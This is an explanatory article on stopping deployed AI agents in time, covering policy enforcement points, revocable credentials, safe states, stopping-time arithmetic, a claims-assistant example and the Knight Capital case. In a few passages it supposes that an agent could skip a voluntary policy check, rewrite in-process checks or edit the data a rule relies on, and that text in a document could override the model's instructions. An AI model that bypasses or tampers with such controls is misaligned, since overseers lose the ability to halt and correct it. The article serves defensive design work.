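# Halting an AI Deployment in Time: Runtime Policy Checks, Revocable Credentials and Safe States

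## What it takes to stop an AI system that acts

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it carry out a task by calling tools. A language model on its own produces text, but with tools it can send an email, change a customer's record, delete a file, deploy a program or move money. An organisation that runs an agent must therefore be able to change or stop the agent's behaviour before it does something irreversible.

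A mechanism for stopping an AI system is popularly called a kill switch. In July 2026 two members of the US Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to halt them. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* quotes the industry analyst Ray Wang, who agrees that people should be able to turn such a system off but says it is “not easy to do.”

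Stopping an AI system that acts is difficult partly because it requires a check that every action must pass, credentials that the organisation can withdraw, and a safe state, chosen in advance, for the system to fall back to. Engineers had all three before language models existed, but agents make them harder to combine. This is easiest to see by following one ordinary action from start to finish.

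### One tool call and five places to stop it

An imaginary insurer uses an agent as a claims assistant. A customer reports a burst pipe and uploads a plumber's invoice for €1,840. The assistant reads the invoice and the policy document, writes an assessment into the claims database and triggers the payment.

The payment begins as text. The insurer's application sends the model the conversation so far, plus a list of the available tools and the arguments that each one takes. The model's reply may contain a tool call, which is a request by the model that the surrounding software perform an action, such as a database query or a payment. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, lists the fields of such a request: an identifier, the name of the tool and the input for it. For the burst pipe they might hold:

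- id: call_0417
- name: issue_payment
- input: claim W-20714, the policyholder's account, 1,840.00, EUR

No money has moved yet, because the model "never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic's *How tool use works* states. The application reads the arguments, contacts the payment service and sends the result back to the model, which produces either another tool call or a final answer. The application repeats this loop until a reply contains no tool calls.

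The earliest place to intervene is the model's output. Cutting it off prevents new tool calls, even if the rest of the software malfunctions, but does not stop a call the application has already received.

The next place to intervene is the tool call, between the request and its execution. The insurer can install a policy enforcement point there, which allows or blocks each action based on the decision of a policy decision point, the component that checks the action against the rules. One rule might permit payments of up to €2,000 on a claim with a matching invoice and send anything larger to a member of staff. The insurer must also decide whether the system will fail closed, refusing actions when the decision point is down, or fail open, letting them through.

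That gap is not always in the insurer's own software. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and they have usually finished before the customer's application receives any record of them. A check in the application would then be too late to stop them, so the enforcement point has to be where the tool runs.

Suppose the call goes ahead. The payment service accepts it because it carries a credential (a key, token or certificate that a system relies on to accept an agent's requests). Revocation makes the credential unusable before it expires, but rarely takes effect everywhere at once. If the token has an hour left to run and the payment service doesn't check with the issuer that it is still valid, the assistant can keep making payments for up to an hour after the order to revoke. The residual access time is the interval after the order during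 which a credential still works somewhere.

The request also has to travel over a network, and an operator can close the route. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular told IT Brew that he favours sending agents' calls through a gateway, where staff can watch for sudden spikes in call rates, unusually large data pulls or repeated refusals. Closing the gateway stops every call that passes through it, including harmless look-ups, but does not stop calls that take another route. The University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, gives a small example. Built-in file tools and shell commands can reach the same files, but different layers govern them, so a control on one does not automatically cover the other.

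The last place is the receiving system, in this case the payment service. OWASP, a software-security organisation known for its lists of common vulnerabilities, advises developers in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* to put authorisation in these downstream systems instead of relying on a model to decide what it may do, and to validate every request against policy. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* gives the same advice for any back-end service that a model's calls can reach. The advantage of a limit inside the payment service is that it applies whichever program sent the request.

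The payment service lacks context. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that many violations arise from a sequence of actions. Reading a database is harmless, and so is sending an email, but doing the first and then the second may leak data, and inspecting either step alone will miss it. An insurer that wants to catch such a sequence needs a check with access to the task's history, which usually means one nearer the agent. I think both a check near the agent and a limit in the payment service are useful, because they catch different mistakes.

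### Telling the model and checking the action

An easier option, which many developers will try first, is to put the rule in the prompt, the text sent to the model with each request. The insurer can instruct the model never to pay more than €2,000 without approval. Kaptein and colleagues grant that such an instruction makes the model statistically less likely to break the rule. But the model may ignore or misinterpret the instruction, or a document it reads may contain text that overrides it, and then nothing prevents the payment.

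Small failure rates add up over many actions. Suppose, for illustration, that a model follows the instruction 999 times in 1,000, independently each time. Over 1,000 claims to which the rule applies, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63 per cent.

A check outside the model evaluates the tool call itself, regardless of the text that led the model to produce it. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the software enforces the permission rules, while instructions in the prompt shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the software allows.

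An external check can still be wrong. In Claude Code's manual mode, a person approves most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In its automatic mode, according to Anthropic, a second model reviews actions instead. The second model can make mistakes just as the first can, and a person with many requests to review may approve them all without looking closely. But once either reviewer refuses an action, the software withholds it, and nothing the acting model writes next can change that.

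Checks that run inside the agent's own process fall in between. Kaptein and colleagues class them as self-regulation because an agent that can write code could in principle change them, and because nobody can audit or update them independently of the agent. Their conceptual paper reports no experiments, so it gives no evidence of how often such checks fail, but its argument about who has authority over the checks does not depend on a failure rate. Two of the three authors list an affiliation with a company, Kyvvu.

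An operator who types "stop" into the conversation adds an instruction to the prompt. The model does not receive it until the application sends the next request, and tool calls from the previous reply may be running in the meantime.

### What carries on after the process ends

Suppose the insurer discovers that the assistant is paying duplicate invoices, and an engineer ends its process. This stops the loop, but the payments may continue.

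Many payment tools put orders in a queue, which a separate program processes later, perhaps in one overnight batch. Stopping the assistant's process does not stop that program, which will pay every duplicate in the queue unless someone pauses the queue as well.

The order to stop also has to target something that all copies of the assistant share. An insurer with a busy claims department probably runs a dozen instances, and the software that manages them starts a replacement whenever one fails, which is normally what the insurer wants. In IT Brew's report, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises IT departments to inventory their agents, divide them into small groups and assign each agent workload an identity, so that staff can limit or revoke its access through the cloud platform's existing controls.

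Agents also hand work to other agents. The claims assistant might pass an invoice to a sub-agent for a fraud check, and the sub-agent runs its own loop and may have its own credential. Stopping the claims assistant leaves the sub-agent running unless the developers built a way to pass the stop order on to it.

Finally, some payments have already left, and what the insurer can do about them depends on whether the effect is reversible, compensable or irreversible. People can undo a reversible effect. For example, if the database keeps old versions, a clerk can restore the assessment that the assistant overwrote. People can't undo a compensable effect, but they can make up for it with a further action. The insurer can ask an honest customer to return a duplicate €1,840, although the ledger will then show two transfers where there should have been none. People can neither undo nor make up for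 an irreversible effect, such as a stranger reading a customer's medical report that the assistant emailed to them. The category depends on circumstances as much as on the type of action, since the same duplicate payment becomes irreversible in practice if the recipient empties the account and disappears.

In the conceptual paper *AI Runtime Infrastructure*, Cruz (2026) observes that once an agent has reached an unrecoverable state, a log can help explain the failure but cannot reverse it. The paper argues for software that intervenes while the agent is running.

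An abrupt stop can also do damage. If the engineer's command arrives after a payment but before the database records it, the claim still appears unpaid, and the restarted assistant may pay it again. Other services may also depend on the assistant. The insurer therefore needs to choose a safe state in advance, meaning a condition in which neither the system nor anything that depends on it does unacceptable harm. The safe state could be "off", but for the claims assistant it might be better to keep reading files and drafting assessments while every payment, including those in the queue, waits for a member of staff.

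### Where the three elements come from

The decision point and the enforcement point come from access control, the branch of computer security that governs who may do what to which resource. *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin, 2000) used both terms to describe how routers controlled which data flows could reserve bandwidth. The enforcement point, in the router, sent a request to the decision point, typically on a separate server, and had to apply the decision that came back. People often trace the terms to XACML, a language for writing access rules, but the standards body OASIS ratified its first version in February 2003, according to TechTarget's *XACML (Extensible Access Control Markup Language)*.

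Two provisions in that framework still seem sound a quarter of a century later. First, the enforcement point had to consult the decision point even when a request carried no policy information, so that nobody could avoid the rules by leaving fields blank. Second, the decision point could notify the enforcement point at any time that it was changing an earlier decision. This second provision is an early form of a halt, because it lets the decision point withdraw an approval it has already given.

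XACML extended the use of a decision point and an enforcement point from network routing to access control in general. The current standard, OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), credits the earlier network definitions and lets the decision point return one of four answers: permit, deny, indeterminate or not applicable. The last two show that a checking component will sometimes have no clear verdict, so someone must decide beforehand what the enforcement point does in those cases.

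The idea reached mainstream corporate security through "zero trust", the principle that a request should not be trusted just because it comes from inside the organisation's network. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) set out this principle in *Zero Trust Architecture*, Special Publication 800-207 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Their rules cover applications and other non-human requesters as well as people, so they suit AI agents too. They compare an enforcement point to an airport security checkpoint, where everyone who has passed through is trusted and the checkpoint can do nothing more about them. They therefore advise keeping the area beyond the checkpoint as small as possible. For the insurer, that means checking at the payment as well as when the assistant logs in.

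Revocable credentials come from identity management, the discipline of establishing who or what is making a request. Because employees leave and keys leak, practitioners gave credentials expiry dates and built ways to withdraw them early. Rose and colleagues combine these controls with the access check. Their decision point has two parts, a policy engine that decides whether to grant access and a policy administrator that carries out the decision. The administrator can issue a credential for a single session, and if the engine withdraws its approval, the administrator signals the enforcement point to shut the connection. For similar reasons, Sherlock recommends time-limited credentials for agents, so that an agent nobody remembers to stop will eventually lose its access.

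The idea of a safe state comes from functional safety engineering, which deals with machinery whose control systems may fail. The field's main standards are IEC 61508, for electrical and electronic systems generally, and ISO 26262, for road vehicles. A train whose brakes clamp when air pressure drops has a simple safe state because it only needs to stand still. An aircraft cannot safely stop in flight, so its designers must provide for continued flight with degraded controls.

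Access control designers tend to treat refusal as the harmless default, whereas safety engineers ask who gets hurt when the machine does nothing. For most of the insurer's payments, failing closed makes the customer wait a day. But if the same assistant also pays for hotel rooms on the night of a house fire, a refusal can leave a family with nowhere to sleep. The insurer has to arrange for a person to take over those payments before it can call the refusal safe.

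### Whether the stop arrives in time

An AI system can have runtime policy checks, revocable credentials and a safe state and still be halted too late. The stopping time runs from the start of unwanted behaviour to its last effect. It includes the time needed to detect the behaviour, decide to halt, transmit the order and let actions already under way finish. The halt is too late if this takes longer than the deadline, which is the time from the start of the behaviour to its first irreversible effect.

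The human part of stopping an AI system can take much longer than the technical part. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that the company's system for halting research jobs ends model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. In a training run in September 2026, before OpenAI announced that system, a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. But Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that there was confusion over whether to stop the run, and that staff ended it by hand two and a half hours later. For the claims assistant, or any other agent that can act, what matters in practice is whether the total stopping time is shorter than the deadline.

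## How much time there is before an action cannot be undone

How long an organisation has to stop an agent depends on what the agent can do, so the first step is to list its possible actions. It is safer to list everything the agent's tools and credentials permit, including actions nobody expects it to take, because a list based on its job description will be too short. The claims assistant's job is to assess and pay claims, but its database tool may also accept a command to delete a claim, and its email tool may send to any address. Some actions also trigger others. For example, changing a claim's status may cause the claims database to email the customer.

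Each action then needs to be classified by whether it can be undone. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry in which an engineer, never the agent, classifies each operation that changes a record as reversible, compensable or irreversible. In its example from commercial insurance, an internal clearance check is reversible, while binding a policy, which commits the insurer to provide cover, is irreversible. The class determines how strict the controls are. Given the same doubt, the software might only monitor a reversible action but send an irreversible one to a human reviewer. Two of the four authors list addresses at runctrl.ai, a vendor, but the registry is simple enough to keep in a spreadsheet.

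Classifying actions as reversible is hard because an action that can be undone now may become permanent later. For each action, someone has to find out how to undo it, who can do so, and how long that remains possible. The time limit is easy to leave out, but nobody can work out a deadline without it.

### Actions that are easy to misjudge

A backup can reverse a deletion only if it contains the deleted file and still exists when someone notices the loss. Suppose the insurer backs up its claims database at 2 a.m., a customer uploads a file at noon, and the assistant deletes it at 4 p.m. No backup contains that file. Older files are in the backup, but restoring the whole database to its 2 a.m. state would erase everyone else's work since then, so an administrator has to extract single records, which takes longer. If the insurer keeps each backup for 30 days and nobody notices the deletion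 until day 31, even the older files are gone. If the assistant's credential also lets it delete backups, the insurer shouldn't count on them at all.

Whether a mistaken email can be corrected depends mostly on its content. If an assistant tells a customer the wrong time for a surveyor's visit, a second email can correct it, so the error is compensable. A second email cannot undo the disclosure of a medical report to a stranger. Recall features generally work only inside one organisation's mail system, so they offer little help. The "undo" button in many mail programs works by briefly delaying sending.

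Software packages cause a similar problem. Suppose the insurer's developers use a programming agent that can publish a package, a bundle of code that other people's systems download from a public registry, often automatically. The publisher can usually withdraw a faulty package, which prevents new downloads but leaves the copies that others have already installed. Publication can therefore be reversed only until the first download, which may come within minutes. After that, the publisher can issue a corrected version, but this won't undo what the faulty code has already done. Withdrawal may also break other programs that depend on the package.

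Disclosure is probably the easiest to miss, because it can happen through tools that only read. A web search changes nothing in the insurer's records, but if the assistant includes a customer's name and diagnosis in the query, it has disclosed both to the search company. The insurer can't replace a diagnosis the way it can replace a leaked password, which does little harm if nobody used it before it was replaced.

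Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* is more cautious and lists financial transactions, deleting or overwriting data, and sending communications as irreversible. That is too coarse for the claims assistant, because people can often correct an overwritten assessment or a duplicate payment. But it's a sensible default until somebody has tried undoing the action and timed it.

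### The stopping time has to be shorter than the deadline

Once the insurer knows how long each action stays undoable, it can compare that with the time a halt takes. The halt comes in time if

detection + decision + propagation + completion of actions under way < deadline

with everything counted from the start of the unwanted behaviour.

Car makers work with nearly the same inequality. ISO 26262, an adaptation of IEC 61508 (ISO, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, 2018), uses a quantity called the fault tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) defines this as the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event. The time to detect the fault plus the time to react and reach a safe state must be less than this interval (Mauser and Wagner, *Centralization potential of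 automotive E/E architectures*, 2024). The condition has only two terms because the car's controller detects the fault and carries out a reaction that its engineers chose years earlier, without waiting for a person.

*Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) applies the same intervals to networks of connected devices and counts the reaction as finished only when the system has reached a controlled state that its operators agreed on beforehand. For an agent, the reaction time therefore includes any delay between someone pressing the stop button and the safe state taking effect.

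Mauser and Wagner also note that spreading a function over many components increases delay, because each one adds some latency. Moving the function onto one central computer shortens the reaction time but creates a single point of failure. An organisation that routes its stop orders through one central service faces the same trade-off.

Plant engineering is a closer match for most agents, because a plant often relies on a person to respond. Plant engineers use the term process safety time, which a Texas Instruments chip manual describes as similar to the fault tolerant time interval. In *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, Akintoye and Harrow (2016) estimate it by dividing the difference between the hazard value and the alarm value by the rate of change. In one of their scenarios, the alarm sounds when the gas leaving a compressor reaches 80 °C, and the design limit is 120 °C. If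 the temperature rose by 10 °C a minute (an invented rate), the operator would have (120 − 80) / 10 = 4 minutes.

That is too little time for a person to respond. Akintoye and Harrow cite the industry guideline EEMUA 191, which recommends giving an operator at least 20 to 30 minutes to detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. They simulated the compressor fault and two others in a petrochemical plant, and in all three the process safety time was well below that minimum. They concluded that an alarm would not be an effective layer of protection in those cases. The remaining option is an automatic shutdown, which engineers call a safety instrumented function. It consists of a sensor, some logic and usually a valve, and it works without an operator.

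Engineers differ on when to start measuring the available time. The IEC 61508-2 definition, as given in EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, starts at the failure. Dearden's *Specifying SIF Response Time* (2022) starts when the safety function trips, because the moment of the original failure may be impossible to establish. In the compressor example, the temperature takes 1.8 minutes to climb from 62 to 80 °C before the trip, so the available time is 5.8 minutes from the failure or 4 minutes from the trip. Either starting point works if the deadline and the stopping time are both measured from it. Counting the deadline from the first bad action but the stopping time from the alert, or from the decision as in OpenAI's figure of 35 seconds, would be a mistake because it leaves out the time spent detecting the problem.

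Detection may also fail altogether, in which case it does not matter how quickly an operator can respond. Akintoye and Harrow describe how a tank's level sensor failed at the Buncefield oil depot in Britain, so the high-level alarm never reached the operator. An independent safety switch then failed to shut off the flow, and the tank overflowed and exploded.

A plant's temperature climbs through every value between 80 and 120 °C, and an engineer can often calculate how fast, but an agent can go from a harmless look-up to an irreversible email in a single call, with no gradual change to monitor. The estimate for an agent therefore has to come from the list of actions. The end point of the interval can be uncertain in cars too. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* criticises current practice for relying on subjective judgement about when the hazardous event begins.

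### A worked example

Suppose that at 2 p.m. the claims assistant starts paying invoices it has already paid, making one call every ten seconds. An alert reaches the staff after five minutes, and a reviewer needs 30 minutes to understand the problem and decide to stop the assistant. The stop order takes one minute to arrive everywhere it is needed, and the last action under way takes two more minutes to finish. These numbers are invented.

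| Phase | Time | Calls made |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5 min | 30 |
| Decision | 30 min | 180 |
| Propagation | 1 min | 6 |
| Completion | 2 min | 0 |
| Total | 38 min | 216 |

If each of those calls were a duplicate payment of €1,840, the insurer would have overpaid by €397,440. A dozen instances with the same fault would make 2,592 calls. Cutting the propagation time from a minute to a second would prevent about six calls per instance, whereas cutting the reviewer's decision time from 30 minutes to ten would prevent 120.

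The insurer could also let the alert stop the assistant automatically and have the reviewer look afterwards. The stopping time would then be 5 + 1 + 2 = 8 minutes. The next table compares the stopping times of both versions with the deadlines of four actions. The deadlines are again invented, and in each case the unwanted behaviour begins with the action at 2 p.m.

| Action | Deadline | 38-minute halt | 8-minute halt |
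|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite an assessment; the database keeps old versions for 30 days | 30 days | In time | In time |
| Add a payment to a batch that leaves at 6 p.m. | 4 hours | In time | In time |
| Send a letter through a mail queue that holds it for 10 minutes | 10 min | Too late | In time |
| Email a medical report to a stranger at once | Seconds | Too late | Too late |

The entries for the payment and the letter are correct only if the stop order also freezes the batch and the mail queue. The insurer also needs enough time after the freeze for staff to remove the bad items.

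Four hours is also too high an estimate of the time available to stop the payment. If the fault had begun at 5:45 p.m., only 15 minutes would have been left, and the 38-minute halt would have come too late. EEMUA's note on process safety time says that the safety system should respond quickly enough under worst-case conditions. For the insurer, the worst case is a duplicate that enters the batch just before 6 p.m. while the reviewer is at dinner.

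Response times can grow, so even a worst case calculated today may be too optimistic next year. A common rule of thumb in plant engineering, which Dearden examines, is to keep the response time below half of the process safety time, which leaves a margin for delays that grow as valves stick and sensors foul. Dearden calls the 50 per cent "somewhat arbitrary" and calculates that, over ten years, it covers a response time that grows each year by 10 per cent of its original value. He recommends setting the margin from the expected growth and then testing whether the estimate holds. Software response times can also grow, for instance when reviewers get more alerts than they used to or the insurer runs more instances. Under the 50 per cent rule, a 38-minute stopping time would need a deadline of more than 76 minutes.

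Automatic stops also interrupt legitimate work when an alert is false. Refineries have the same problem where shutting down and restarting takes a long time. In *Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations*, Gould (2025) recommends using process safety time analysis to decide where it is safe to delay a trip (an automatic shutdown), so that a passing disturbance doesn't shut the plant. The insurer can likewise have a person check the alert first when the worst-case deadline is long, and stop the AI automatically when it's short.

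Neither approach helps with the medical report. The insurer would learn of the problem only from the email itself, after it had been sent, so even instant detection and an instant stop would come too late. The email needs a check before it is sent, as does any other action that takes effect at once and does irreversible harm the first time, such as deleting the only copy of a file or publishing a customer's data.

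Koch (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the governance side in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*. His rubric assigns a rule to runtime enforcement when harm must be prevented beforehand and mistakes are hard to undo, but only if software can observe the relevant facts and apply a clear rule to them. For a purchasing agent, "purchases above €5,000 need human approval" qualifies, while "supplier rankings should be fair" does not. Some irreversible actions are hard to judge by rule, such as sending a letter that refuses a bereaved family's claim. Koch sends ambiguous or high-impact decisions to a person by default. That seems right for such a letter, since it cannot be unsent, though his paper proposes the method without testing it.

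### Buying time, and what it costs

When a halt can't be fast enough, the insurer can sometimes delay the point at which an action becomes irreversible. With soft deletion, the delete command only hides a record, and a separate program erases it after, say, 30 days. This protects records only if the assistant's credential doesn't allow it to erase them permanently. Soft deletion takes more storage, but the larger drawback is privacy, because the insurer still holds data that it appears to have deleted, and an intruder could steal it. A customer with a legal right to erasure may also object to the wait.

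A payment hold makes each payment wait for a fixed period after the assistant enters it. Unlike the 6 p.m. batch, a two-hour hold gives the insurer two hours to stop any payment, whatever time it was entered. Customers are paid later as a result, and if the insurer exempts urgent payments such as emergency hotel rooms, it has to check those before they go out.

A hold is also useless if nobody checks the payment while it waits. Bhadane and colleagues describe a claims agent that may approve up to $5,000 by itself and approves $4,800. Before the payment leaves, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200, which requires a senior reviewer. Their proposed software checks again just before dispatch. In a replay of 42 scripted cases, 15 approvals became invalid after the agent had given them. The software held 14 of those actions and had to compensate for one that had already gone through. They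 compared the software with a system designed never to recheck, and they say the result doesn't show that it is better than other designs that check at dispatch. Since they wrote the cases, the replay also can't show how often real claims change between approval and payment.

Delaying outgoing email, like placing a hold on a payment, leaves time to cancel it. A 10-minute delay would be enough for the 8-minute halt in the example, though with little margin. The delay is a nuisance for a customer waiting on the phone for a confirmation, and it can make a one-time login code useless.

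Limits on rate and value restrict how many bad payments can follow the first, but they don't delay that one. If the insurer caps the assistant's payments at €20,000 a day, the payment service accepts ten duplicates of €1,840, which total €18,400, and refuses the eleventh. That refusal comes 100 seconds after the first duplicate and more than three minutes before the alert. A rate limit of one payment every five minutes would have let through eight duplicates before the stop order took effect, for a total of €14,720 instead of €397,440.

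These limits delay valid payments on busy days. If a storm leads to 300 valid claims, a limit of one payment every five minutes means the last customer waits about 25 hours, and staff will want to raise the limit just when errors are hardest to spot. The limits must also apply to all instances combined, because a dozen instances with a limit of €20,000 each can spend €240,000.

For new software, the equivalent is a staged rollout. The insurer's programming agent might release a new version to 1 per cent of customers, wait a day and then continue. A bad version would then harm far fewer people, although the harm to them may still be irreversible. But urgent security fixes take longer to reach everyone, and two versions run during the rollout, so staff need to know which machines have which version.

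### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker that handled roughly a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, is a well-documented case of a firm losing track of how long it had before its actions could not be undone. The case involved conventional trading software, not AI. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

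Knight was preparing for a new trading programme that would open at the New York Stock Exchange on 1 August. From 27 July, it installed new code in stages on the eight servers of its order router, which splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the market. A technician missed one server. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake. The early stages could hardly have exposed it, because the programme had not yet opened.

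The eighth server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the part that counted completed trades and triggered the function to stop, but never retested the rest of the function. The new code reused the setting that had once switched the old function on. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server on 1 August, the old function started running and kept sending orders to the market long after it had filled the customers' requests.

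The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. It lost over $460 million, an average of about $10.2 million for each minute the router ran, although it realised the loss on the resulting positions rather than steadily over the 45 minutes. In the terms used here, the trades were compensable because Knight could trade its way out of the positions by taking that loss.

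Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one account when the market opened at 9:30 a.m. The delay came after that, because they had no quick way to tell where the position came from and no procedure for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system had also sent staff 97 emails with an error message that named the old function, but Knight had not designed those emails as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them when they came in.

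The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which were the ones working correctly. Those servers also still had the old function, and with the new code gone, incoming orders triggered it there as well.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the shares piled up, which could have helped, but the limit wasn't connected to the router and the monitoring screen didn't display it. If the unwanted positions had grown steadily to their final total of about $6.65 billion, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies of one trading group. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule that requires brokers to control their access to the market.

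## Checking each action against policy before it runs

Knight Capital's $2 million limit did not protect the firm because it was not connected to the router sending the orders. A limit prevents an action only if the software that carries out the action must check the limit first. For an agent, this means putting a check between the model's tool call and its execution.

Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, specifies how such a check should work. AARM is a set of requirements that any vendor could implement, and Errico reports no tests of a working system, but the sequence of steps is a useful template:

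1. The policy enforcement point intercepts the tool call and holds it.
2. It gathers the context, such as the user's original request, the identities of the agent and of the person it acts for, and what the agent has already read and done.
3. The policy decision point compares the call and its context with the rules.
4. It returns a verdict: allow, deny, modify, defer or escalate.
5. The enforcement point runs the call or withholds it.
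6. It logs the call, the verdict, the rule behind the verdict and the outcome.

"Modify" means running the call with changed arguments, for example after removing an outside address from an email's CC line. "Defer" means holding the call until missing information arrives, and "escalate" means holding it until a person decides. Under AARM, the decision point must defer a call when a rule refers to information that the session doesn't contain yet, or when two rules of equal priority give different verdicts. If the information doesn't arrive within a set time, the system must deny the call. Any later call that needs the result of a deferred call must also wait.

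### One rule and two payments

The insurer could write this rule for its claims assistant:

```
on issue_payment(claim, account, amount):
    if the claim record is unavailable:         defer
    if paid(claim) + amount > invoiced(claim):  deny
    if amount > 2,000 EUR:                      escalate
    otherwise:                                  allow
```

The assistant first asks to pay €1,840 on claim W-20714, the burst pipe. The claim record shows an invoice for €1,840 and no payments so far. The payment would not bring the total above the invoiced amount, and it is below €2,000, so the verdict is "allow" and the payment goes ahead.

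Ten seconds later the assistant requests the same payment again. The record now shows €1,840 paid, and a second payment would bring the total to €3,680, which is more than the invoice, so the verdict is "deny". The software returns the verdict and the reason to the model, which can move on to the next claim. In the earlier example, the assistant made 216 duplicate payments before the halt took effect. This rule would have refused all of them, however long the reviewer took.

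The rule works only if the record is up to date. If two instances of the assistant request the same payment within a second, both requests may pass the check because neither payment has been recorded yet. The decision point therefore has to reserve the amount when it allows a payment, before it checks another call on the same claim.

AARM requires a cryptographically signed record of every action. It makes sense to log the verdict before the call runs and the outcome afterwards, because an entry with a verdict but no outcome then identifies an action that was still under way when someone stopped the assistant. Kaptein and colleagues point out that such a log contains the data it is meant to protect. They suggest that auditors might have broad access to the verdicts but restricted access to the contents of the calls.

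### What makes the check binding

Some agents consult a policy engine voluntarily and could skip it. Kaptein and colleagues argue that a check provides a guarantee only if no action can run without passing through it. They describe a product from Kyvvu, a company two of them are affiliated with, in which agents call the engine before each step. By their standard, this provides a guarantee only if the surrounding software prevents agents from skipping the call.

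The insurer therefore has to find every route to each possible action on its list. A payment might start with the payment tool, a file upload to the overnight batch, or an edit to the table that the batch program reads. In the design by Bhadane and colleagues, the agent can't contact the payment service directly. Only a separate connector holds the credential, and it must obtain permission before each consequential call, including each retry. The design doesn't guarantee a check on actions that take another route, such as a direct database edit.

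Tools that run arbitrary code make full coverage much harder. A script can read a file, change a record and contact a website, all within a single checked step. A payment tool with fields for recipient and amount is easier to govern because a rule can test both. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a policy engine that researchers at Google developed with a colleague from the University of Massachusetts Amherst. In one test, they switched off the Python execution tool and required rules on which shell commands an agent could use.

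The agent must also be unable to change the check. Keeping the rules on another machine helps, but the agent may still be able to change the data they use. The claims assistant writes assessments into the claims database. If it could also edit the invoiced amount, it could get a duplicate payment allowed without changing the rule. Bhadane and colleagues store an agent's statements separately from recorded facts, so that a summary can't overwrite the documents it summarises. The recorded facts can still be wrong, because the software that extracts them can misread an invoice.

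Finally, the check must fail closed. AARM's conformance rules forbid any mode that lets calls bypass the check when it is unavailable. Inconsistently, the specification also lets developers configure checks inside the agent's own software to fail open, though it recommends against this. The stricter rule seems right for payments, but it means that if the decision point works 99.9 per cent of the time, the assistant can't pay anyone for almost nine hours a year. Kaptein and colleagues recommend redundant decision points and health monitoring, with timeouts that block the action by default.

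### Where to put the check

An organisation can check calls in the agent's software, at a gateway or in the receiving system. The first two rows below follow Errico.

| Place | Information available | Calls that can miss the check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's software | The user's request, the full history and the agent's memory | Calls from code that the developers did not connect to the check |
| Gateway | Requests and responses that pass through it; the user's request only if the application sends it along | Direct web requests, database connections, local files and shell commands |
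| Receiving system | The request and the system's own records | Actions in any other system |

A check inside the agent's software has the most information, but a programming mistake can bypass it most easily. A gateway is more independent and can keep a history of the calls it handles. Developers usually only have to change the address the agent sends its calls to, but the organisation also has to close every other network route to the tools.

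Actions can also be checked in the operating system's kernel, the core through which every program reaches files and the network. A check there is very hard to avoid and can enforce fixed bans on particular addresses or files. But software at that level records only that a process opened a connection or wrote some data, which is not enough to tell an email to a customer from a database query. Errico considers a kernel check a useful backstop but says it cannot meet AARM's requirements alone.

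Organisations that use a vendor-hosted agent may control neither the agent's code nor its network. They then depend on the vendor to pause the agent before each tool call, send the details to the organisation's decision point and wait for the verdict. A notification sent while the tool is running would be too late. If the vendor offers no such pause, the organisation can still check calls that arrive at its own systems.

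For the insurer, a gateway that keeps a history of each task would complement the limit in the payment service. Errico also recommends layering checks, although the comparison of where to place them is based on reasoning about design rather than measurements.

### Rules that need a history

Many rules depend on what an agent has done before. Kaptein and colleagues express a rule as a function

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

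where A is the agent's identity, P the path of steps it has completed, s* the step it proposes and Σ a set of facts shared across all agents. The result is the probability that the proposed step breaks the rule. Ordinary access control usually needs only the agent's identity and the type of action. A rule that requires human approval before any external message also needs P, because the software has to look for an earlier approval.

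The shared facts matter when a violation involves more than one agent. Suppose a bank must keep its advisory staff and traders apart, and an advisory agent reads about a confidential deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent may have acted within its own permissions, so only a record that covers both can reveal the problem. Similarly, if the claims assistant's fraud-check sub-agent reads a medical report and returns a summary, the assistant's own record should show that it now holds medical data. Kaptein and colleagues leave open how much of a sub-agent's history to pass back.

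The decision point can keep just a few values for each task, such as the most sensitive type of data the agent has read, whether a person has given approval and the number of steps so far. It updates these values after each step, so it doesn't have to reread the whole path.

Combining many rules is harder. Kaptein and colleagues calculate the chance that a step breaks at least one rule as

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

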